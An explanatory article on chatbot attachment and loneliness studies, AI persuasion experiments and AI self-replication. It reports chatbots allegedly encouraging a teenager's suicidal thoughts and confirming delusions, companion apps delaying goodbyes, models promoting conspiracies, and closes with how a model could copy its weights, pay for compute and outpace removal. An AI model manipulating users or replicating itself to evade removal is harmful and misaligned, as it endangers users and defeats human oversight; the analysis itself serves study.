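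Some users mourned GPT-4o as a lost companion. Customers of the companion app Replika had reacted similarly when the company changed a romantic feature, according to *ШІ-чатботи можуть стати емоційно близькими, але це має ризики*, a report by the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users grieved after a companion's personality update. These episodes are good evidence of separation distress, one of the four signs of attachment. They don't show how common it is, since contented users rarely post about an update, and some of those who complained about losing GPT-4o just preferred its writing. The film *Her* ends with a similar loss, but its operating systems leave of their own accord. Real users depend on a company's decisions about which models to keep running, and one teenager told Figueroa that "if the servers shut down, we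 are just out of luck".

### What MIT and OpenAI assigned, and what they didn't

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a form of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a subject (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything the participant liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

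In the revised version of the study, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

The second result, which made most of the headlines, is only a correlation, because the trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone who had a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it, which would produce the same correlation. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't test whether using ChatGPT at all makes people lonelier.

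*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an early summary, was more encouraging about voices. It reported that voice was associated with better well-being after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because participants chose their hours after the researchers had assigned the voices, so comparing people with equal hours no longer compares random groups.

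Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them, and compared the results with 4,076 survey responses. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, while most people's conversations were fairly neutral or about tasks. An average over all users would therefore hide problems in this minority, and a trial would need far more than 981 people to include many of them.

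### Do companions relieve loneliness?

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. This relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos did, and about as much as talking to another person. The relief came mostly from feeling heard. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers limited their claim to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week.

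Results over longer periods are less favourable. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted daily with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

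*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises two objections to this trial: the paired students had met briefly face to face, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. The first is more serious because a student's partner might become a friend on campus, which makes the trial less purely a comparison of human and chatbot text messages. But the possibility of a real friendship is a large part of what people can offer and chatbots can't, so removing it would make the comparison fairer but less realistic.

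A much larger French trial had even worse results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned people either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice or to carry on as usual. The trial involved 12,365 adults over 28 days, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The group with the daily conversations rated them as pleasant but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone.

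Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that a conversation with a chatbot may sometimes prolong brooding over a grievance and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. If that is right, the short and long experiments don't contradict each other. A chat can cheer someone up in the evening and still leave them lonelier at the end of the month if they would otherwise have phoned a friend.

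This is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with a chatbot can make an average adult lonelier, because the researchers assigned the conversations and included a group without them. However, a trial this large can detect changes too small for anyone to notice. The participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, and a person told to discuss her private life every day may feel lonelier because she keeps thinking about it. Many of them would never have sought out such conversations, so the effect on people who look for a companion could be better or worse.

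The setting may also matter. A New York pilot programme with nearly 1,000 older adults reported a fall in loneliness, according to Osmonbekov, and housebound people may have less time with friends for a chatbot to replace. But this is weaker evidence than a difference between two randomly assigned groups, because people who join when they are especially lonely often feel somewhat better later anyway.

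### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues asked whether a chatbot's warmth causes attachment, and they could vary the warmth very precisely. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. The researchers worked out a fixed list, called a steering vector, which makes the model friendlier when added to those numbers:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the model joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the user, while at λ = −1 its replies were cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 adults to one of five doses and, separately, to emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

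At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also wanted AI companionship more in future, by about 6 points. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. People were most drawn to a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about 0.3, though this relies on another language model's ratings.

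The chatbots' warmth had no measurable effect on mental or social health. Participants who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A difference of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less and to want it more or less. They found "signals of dependency formation" in the 23 per cent who liked it less and wanted it more. About a quarter of participants would land in that group by chance alone, so the comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. This is a small effect of a short exposure, and it concerns ratings, not an illness. Still,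 it supports the worry about training on approval, since a company that tests a chatbot for only one conversation would see the 11-point advantage but not the later effects.

### Following users for a year

Trials seldom last longer than a month, so evidence about longer periods comes from surveys that question the same people repeatedly. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn of the University of British Columbia followed more than 2,000 people for a year, surveying them every three months, 404 Media reports. People who were lonelier went on to use chatbots more for company, and those who used them more went on to feel lonelier. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* notes that the researchers called the analysis exploratory and urged caution. A third factor, such as a divorce, could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

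Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at first tended to use it more for companionship later and to tell it more about themselves. In the second survey, heavy users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

The researchers write that the lower well-being was "mainly explained" by lost time with people, but their results don't support that. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others was associated with 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations. The remaining link between intensity and well-being was 0.06, three times as large, though not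 reliably distinguishable from zero. The same survey measured both time with others and well-being, so unhappy people may have gone out less. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, and their outcomes are unknown.

### Is it addiction?

For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), Karen Shen and colleagues at UBC collected 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they were, and compared the posts with Griffiths's six components of addiction. They found three patterns: role-play in fantasy worlds, attachment to the chatbot as a friend or lover, and endless question-and-answer sessions. About 7 per cent of the posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment. Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, or kept deleting and reinstalling the app. Users who had become emotionally attached said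 real-world relationships helped them most in cutting down.

The posts show that some people experience their chatbot use as compulsive and suffer from it. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers chose posts in which people had already described the problem. A post also isn't enough to establish a diagnosis. A student who writes that she can't stop may have a lasting disorder or may be struggling only briefly before exams, and chatbot addiction is not yet a recognised diagnosis.

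A critical review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots found that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead saw a wide spectrum of involvement, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that companions can draw unusually strongly on people's need for attachment, and cites the relief that users get from feeling heard.

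Part of this dispute is about how many of the four signs are enough to count as attachment. Separation distress is well documented, and so is turning to a chatbot for comfort. There is much less evidence that having a chatbot to return to makes anyone more confident in facing the world. Chatbot addiction may not be distinct from other addictions, since a person who neglects everything for a role-playing chatbot might otherwise have had the same problem with video games. The reviewers' conclusion is about what researchers have shown, and does not mean that the users in those Reddit posts have nothing to worry about.

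### Deaths and delusions in court

The most serious claims about companion chatbots come from lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son took his own life. She alleged that the company had designed chatbots that drew him into an intense and sexualised relationship, and that it had failed to protect him. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, having considered only whether they would succeed if her account of the facts were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. By then Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. Neither the ruling nor the settlement established that a chatbot caused the death.

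In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he broke the company's rules, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four over deaths and three over delusions or breakdowns.

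Chatbots could plausibly contribute to delusions, since a chatbot that tends to agree with users may also agree with a false belief. The research summarised by 24tv.ua includes conversations in which chatbots kept confirming delusional ideas. These conversations don't establish whether chatbots cause delusions in healthy people or reinforce delusions that had already begun. Headlines often omit this distinction. The headline of Harrison Dupré's (2026) *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* says chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, while the summary says that a paper linked extensive use to severe outcomes, including suicide.

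Individual court cases, however well documented, can't show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the rate of crises among its users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use a chatbot, and 100 of them would have had a crisis this year without it. If the chatbot pushes five others into a crisis and helps ten of the 100 avoid one, the total falls to 95. Five families then have a just complaint, although the chatbot has reduced the number of crises. If it harms the same five people but helps nobody, the total rises to 105, and the same five families go to court. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

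OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With some 800 million weekly users, each share comes to about 1.2 million people. Many in the first group would have been in danger without the chatbot, but that does not excuse bad answers from it.

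Researchers can rarely see people's private chats with chatbots, so a Carnegie Mellon University team described in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reads court documents to learn how these conversations go wrong. The documents cover only conversations that led to lawsuits, and lawyers choose which passages to quote. The team is therefore also simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users, which could let companies look for dangerous patterns without exposing real people to them.

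### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have mostly acted on self-harm, children and disclosure. The table compares two American state laws, a proposed federal law and China's rules. China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026, but the table's entry for them is based on the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025.

| | Reminder that it isn't human | Users in crisis | Minors |
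|---|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | everyone, at the start and every three hours | companies must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | no separate rules |
| California, in force since January 2026 | everyone who might otherwise be misled; known minors also every three hours | companies must have a protocol and publish it | break reminders; measures against sexual content |
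| China, draft | everyone, repeated when a user shows signs of dependence; a prompt to pause after two hours | a person must take over the conversation | a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 | everyone, at the start and every 30 minutes | criminal penalties for chatbots that encourage suicide | no AI companions; age checks for all users |

According to Figueroa, the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved the GUARD Act by June 2026. She objects that the bill neglects dependence that grows slowly. A ban would also take companions away from teenagers who benefit from them, and age checks require adults to prove who they are before they can talk about their troubles in private.

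The Chinese draft deals with dependence most directly. It forbids companies from aiming to replace users' social lives or make them addicted. It also requires that users can easily end a conversation, which would rule out chatbots pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye. However, a company has to monitor its users' emotions to notice dependence, and people confide in chatbots partly because they expect nobody to be watching. The Californian bill included a clause against unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed it before they passed the law.

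How a law defines "companion" chatbots matters as much as the duties it imposes. Most of the British adults who sought company from AI got it from general-purpose assistants, and it's debatable how far such a law covers those.

The most popular measure against emotional attachment is to remind users that the chatbot isn't real, but researchers doubt that this works. Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University warns in WXPR's *Wisconsin and Michigan researchers* that some vulnerable users see a chatbot as their only safe outlet. Repeated reminders could make them feel worse. A reminder shown every three hours is most likely to reach people who talk to a chatbot for that long, and many of them may be lonely.

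Shen, by contrast, thinks reminders could help. She told UBC News that some users don't realise a chatbot isn't real. A single notice at the start would inform those users without interrupting anyone in distress. It would tell other users nothing new, since they already know, as ELIZA's users did. Figueroa would rather have chatbots encourage young people to talk to parents, friends or professionals. Researchers could test both ideas as they tested warmth, by randomly assigning users to get reminders, referrals or neither and asking them a month later how lonely they feel.

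## How far chatbots can change people's minds

Some users do become attached to chatbots, but the fear of seductive assistants goes further. It holds that attachment gives the machine, or whoever runs it, power over what people believe and do. This combines three claims:

- Chatbots can change people's opinions.
- They do so better than people can.
- Emotional closeness is what makes them persuasive.

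Any of these could be true without the others. A chatbot might persuade millions of people even if its writing is dry and impersonal, and people might love a chatbot that has no influence on how they vote.

### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "Britain should build more nuclear power stations". A computer picks half of them at random to chat with a program that argues for the statement. The others chat with the same program about gardening. (The numbers are invented.)

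| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 42 | 54 | +12 |
| Gardening (control) | 42 | 44 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 12 − 2 = 10 points. People's answers drift a little when they answer the same question twice, and without the gardening group the researchers would have counted that drift as part of the argument's effect.

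An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It also doesn't measure how many people changed sides, since somebody who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Two studies drew wide attention to chatbot persuasion. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it was given details such as its opponent's age and politics, but without them it was not reliably more persuasive. This suggested that chatbots' persuasiveness depended mainly on personal data.

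*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, suggested otherwise. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition. The team varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased the effect.

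| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| a conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| an instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
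| personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional opinion change. They persuaded less than with the plain instruction when they tried to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences without judging them.

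Persuasion also doesn't require an expensive model. Choosing among draft replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The main drawback was lower accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent with other instructions. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

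A chatbot can also influence people without being asked to. In a voice experiment, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), every group that talked to a language model changed its opinions more than the control group, including the group whose model had no instructions to persuade.

### Debating champions and professional canvassers

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared messages from language models with messages from people. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

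In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported that AI was clearly more persuasive than people in live conversation. Across four experiments, 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. In three of the experiments, the partner argued for a position on British policy. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

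| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

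The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and shortened its replies to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference in speed may also explain the earlier draw, since someone writing a single message can take as long as they like.

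The experiment favored the chatbot in other ways too. Canvassers usually talk to people, but here they had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or facial expressions. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied. All the pairs were strangers, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot would be more persuasive than someone's sister or family doctor.

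### Is it the warmth?

Chatbots may be more persuasive when users feel close to them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) cites marketing research in which attempts to influence people were often more effective after longer or more personal interactions. But it notes that the tricks companion apps use to delay a user's goodbye may work without a relationship, because even a short chat can make someone curious.

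Personal details added less than half a point in the later study of 76,977 people, though they had seemed very important in Salvi's debates. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) also point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that the AI tailored every conversation in Costello's 2024 experiment to the participant. That experiment therefore couldn't show whether tailoring made a difference.

Yazan and colleagues separately varied an AI assistant's warmth and how it tailored its explanations to the user. They asked 407 people in Britain to imagine that a city was planning flood barriers and that its experts recommended setting money aside for risks. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated, using the same prepared points for everyone. When warm, it greeted participants, praised their questions and used emojis. When tailored, it explained the points by relating them to the participant's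 job or hobbies.

The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. Combining them made it about 4 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. The praise may have looked like salesmanship, and the analogies may have weakened the argument. The assistant's style did not measurably affect decisions. In every group, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

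Emojis and phrases like "great question" don't amount to a relationship, though, and the whole session took about twelve minutes. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) found a larger effect from a little rapport. Participants talked to an AI persuader alongside a second AI, which in some groups came to agree with the persuader. Attitudes changed most when the second AI agreed and the session had also included an icebreaker. But much of the effect came from the second AI's apparent agreement, which is a different influence from fondness for the persuader.

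The slowed-down AI in the contest with the debaters provides indirect evidence that chatbots persuade more through the quantity of their arguments than through closeness. People rated it 7.5 points more human than the fast version, but it persuaded them less. They also rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. However, they felt about 7 points less understood, so slowing the AI changed more than the information it gave them.

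Kirk and colleagues gave people a warmer or colder chatbot for a month, and had a separate group talk to one only once. Over the month, people with warmer chatbots said they relied on them slightly more than people with colder ones did, by 2.7 points on a measure that includes acting on the chatbot's advice. By the end, they were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious. Among people who had only one conversation, warmth made no measurable difference to that belief.

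This is the closest thing to evidence that a relationship with a chatbot can change someone's beliefs. But the warm versions talked as though they had feelings, which is a kind of testimony about whether AI is conscious. The same chatbot might have no special influence on its user's views about taxes. To find out, researchers could give people a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, have it argue for a policy, and compare the shifts in opinion. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

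Surveys of ordinary users can't easily show whether feeling close to a chatbot makes people more likely to follow its advice. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot when it was warmer and also when it was more competent. So if users who feel close to a chatbot also follow its advice, that may just be because the advice is good.

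Closeness could also give a chatbot influence without making its arguments any more convincing, because people keep coming back to it. Suppose one conversation moves a user by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any shift is left after a month. If she has the same kind of conversation every month and each adds another 10 points, the total just after a conversation approaches

10 + 4 + 1.6 + ... = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7

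and falls back to about 6.7 before the next one. A single conversation, by contrast, would soon leave almost nothing. The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since by then she has heard the arguments.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help test this assumption. In the study, 770 Italians argued with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks and reported how far their opinions had changed. But every participant talked to a model, so there is no control group to show how much opinions would have drifted anyway.

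### From opinion to action

People who come to support a cause may still do nothing for it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

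Chatbots can therefore influence people's actions as well as their answers to a questionnaire, but different methods worked best for each. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. The most successful approach, which let the model combine all the methods, raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

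The team found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures, but the two experiments included only 15 and 8 comparisons, too few to reveal a modest link. Still, the result limits the case for giving people more arguments, which has strong support as a way to change opinions but little as a way to change actions. Facts about the issue got fewer signatures than every other method, including emotional appeals.

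In the contest with the canvassers, an AI and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly donation, so the threefold advantage may not carry over to larger sums.

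In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how often people chose sponsored books, an outcome closer to what an advertiser would want. People picking at random would have chosen them 20 per cent of the time. The actual share ranged from 22 to 61 per cent across versions of the experiment. This supports the worry that whoever runs an assistant could steer what people buy, even if they have no long relationship with the assistant.

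### Paid participants and fading effects

Researchers paid most of the participants in these experiments to take part. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. But they had set the time aside and expected to discuss something. A person at home who gets a 300-word message about housing policy can just close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, but those reports don't show whether the conversations changed anyone's vote.

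Most effects also shrink. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 study, people had kept 36 to 42 per cent of the initial shift. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the contest with the debaters answered questions again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

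*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the effects had not faded after two weeks. In one comparison, a chatbot argued for stricter moral standards, and participants judged the behaviour as harshly two weeks later as they had right after the chat. That group had only 26 people, and two weeks is short compared with the other follow-ups.

A 2-point effect after most of a year is small for one person, but it could matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough undecided voters. Reaching them is the hard part for a campaign, while a popular assistant already has a large audience.

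### False beliefs, in both directions

The same persuasive power can correct mistaken beliefs, as Costello's 2024 experiment showed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to conspiracy theories that are still developing, when facts may be scarce.

But a model can also argue for a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people are not inherently more resistant to a misleading AI than to an informative one. However, large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against conspiracy theories. Arguing against them also strongly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for them had little effect on the posts. Later corrections reversed the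 damage done by the misleading AI.

People are not good at protecting themselves by spotting errors. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A warning may help a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group also learned what the model was trying to achieve.

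Developers can do more to keep chatbots from spreading falsehoods. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting false theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Neither safeguard stops a propagandist who runs his own copy of a small open model.

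## AI systems that copy themselves

The fourth popular fear is that an AI model will copy itself onto other people's computers until nobody can find all the copies. People who write about this often borrow from older ideas about computer worms and tiny machines that build more of themselves. Different things limit the spread of each of the three, so evidence that one is possible is weak evidence about the others.

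### Machines that build machines

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that builds from a plan would need a plan of itself, and that plan would apparently have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this problem by having the machine use one description twice. The machine first follows the description to build a new body, then copies the description without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new body. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

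The engineer Eric Drexler turned replication into a popular fear with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a microscopic machine that assembles a copy of itself from nearby molecules in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion. He calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth within two days if they didn't run out of material first. "Grey goo" became the nickname for a swarm that eats everything living.

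Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider public in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons because a bomb explodes only once, while the products of these technologies might escape and multiply into the millions. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

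By then Drexler's scenario was much better known than his caveats, and in 2004 he backed away from it. He and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators, because a fixed factory would be simpler to build and more efficient. They also argued that a machine that could feed itself in the wild would be too hard to design for anyone to make one by accident, though Drexler still thought somebody might build one on purpose. He also said he regretted the term "grey goo". The fear persisted, as Nick Bilton's 2014 column shows. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

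### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the most famous early one on 2 November 1988. He designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy and, if so, to leave. But he worried that administrators would make their machines falsely report having one, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often. The worm didn't delete or steal anything, but copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The usual estimate, little more than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. A court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

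Copying can therefore do damage even if the copies have no harmful purpose, because they use up the resources of the machines they run on. As in the flash crash of 2010, the program was simple and followed its instructions exactly.

Worms spread fast because they are small. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long, about the size of a few sentences of text, and reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes. But an ordinary worm can only get into machines that are vulnerable to the attacks its author wrote.

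### A model that moves its own weights

A language model normally can't read its own weights, so it can't copy itself the way a computer worm does. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) compares this to von Neumann's problem. The study uses tiny models, with 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, to test whether a model can write out a program that trains a successor, which then writes out the same program.

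An agent with access to a computer's files can replicate much more easily, by copying the file that contains its weights and starting a second instance. It doesn't need to know what the weights mean. It only has to do the copying half of von Neumann's scheme, because people have already built the computer. Grey goo is a misleading picture of this process, since a model can multiply only as far as there are suitable machines to run it.

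The copies are exact, so natural selection has no variation to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out that this is self-replication without Darwinian evolution. A thousandth copy would be no more capable than the first unless earlier copies had left useful information for it to read.

To keep going, a model that copies itself needs its own weights, which anyone can download for an open model but which a company keeps on guarded servers for a closed one. Beyond that it needs four things:

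- **Access:** permission to use another computer, or a way to get in without it.
- **A place to run:** enough memory and processing power on that computer. Most computers have too little for a capable model.
- **Money or stolen computing:** somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity.
- **Survival:** each copy has to last long enough to replace itself, while owners, hosting companies and the police try to remove it.

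An AI system could rent computers instead of breaking into them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller models that managed to copy themselves ran on a machine that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. At that price, a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and about twice that to support a second copy. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions selling its work on a freelancing website as one possible source of income.

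Headlines use "AI worm" for at least two other things. One is a program that copies itself but uses a company's model through stolen accounts. The model stays where it is, so the company can stop every copy of the program by closing the accounts. The other is text that gets AI applications to pass it on, like a chain letter, without moving the model or any program.

### When copies spread and when they die out

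Whether the number of copies grows depends on how many new ones each copy makes before somebody removes it:

new copies per copy = attempts a day × success rate × days before removal

In an invented example, each copy tries to copy itself twice a day, one attempt in five succeeds, and defenders remove each copy after two days. Each copy then makes 2 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 new ones on average. A hundred copies make 80, those make 64, and the outbreak ends after about 500 copies, including the original hundred.

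If removal takes five days instead, each copy makes 2 × 0.2 × 5 = 2 new copies before it is removed. A hundred copies become 200, then 400, and after ten rounds there are more than 100,000. This growth comes entirely from slower removal, since the copies are no more capable than before. With these numbers, the population grows whenever removal takes longer than two and a half days.

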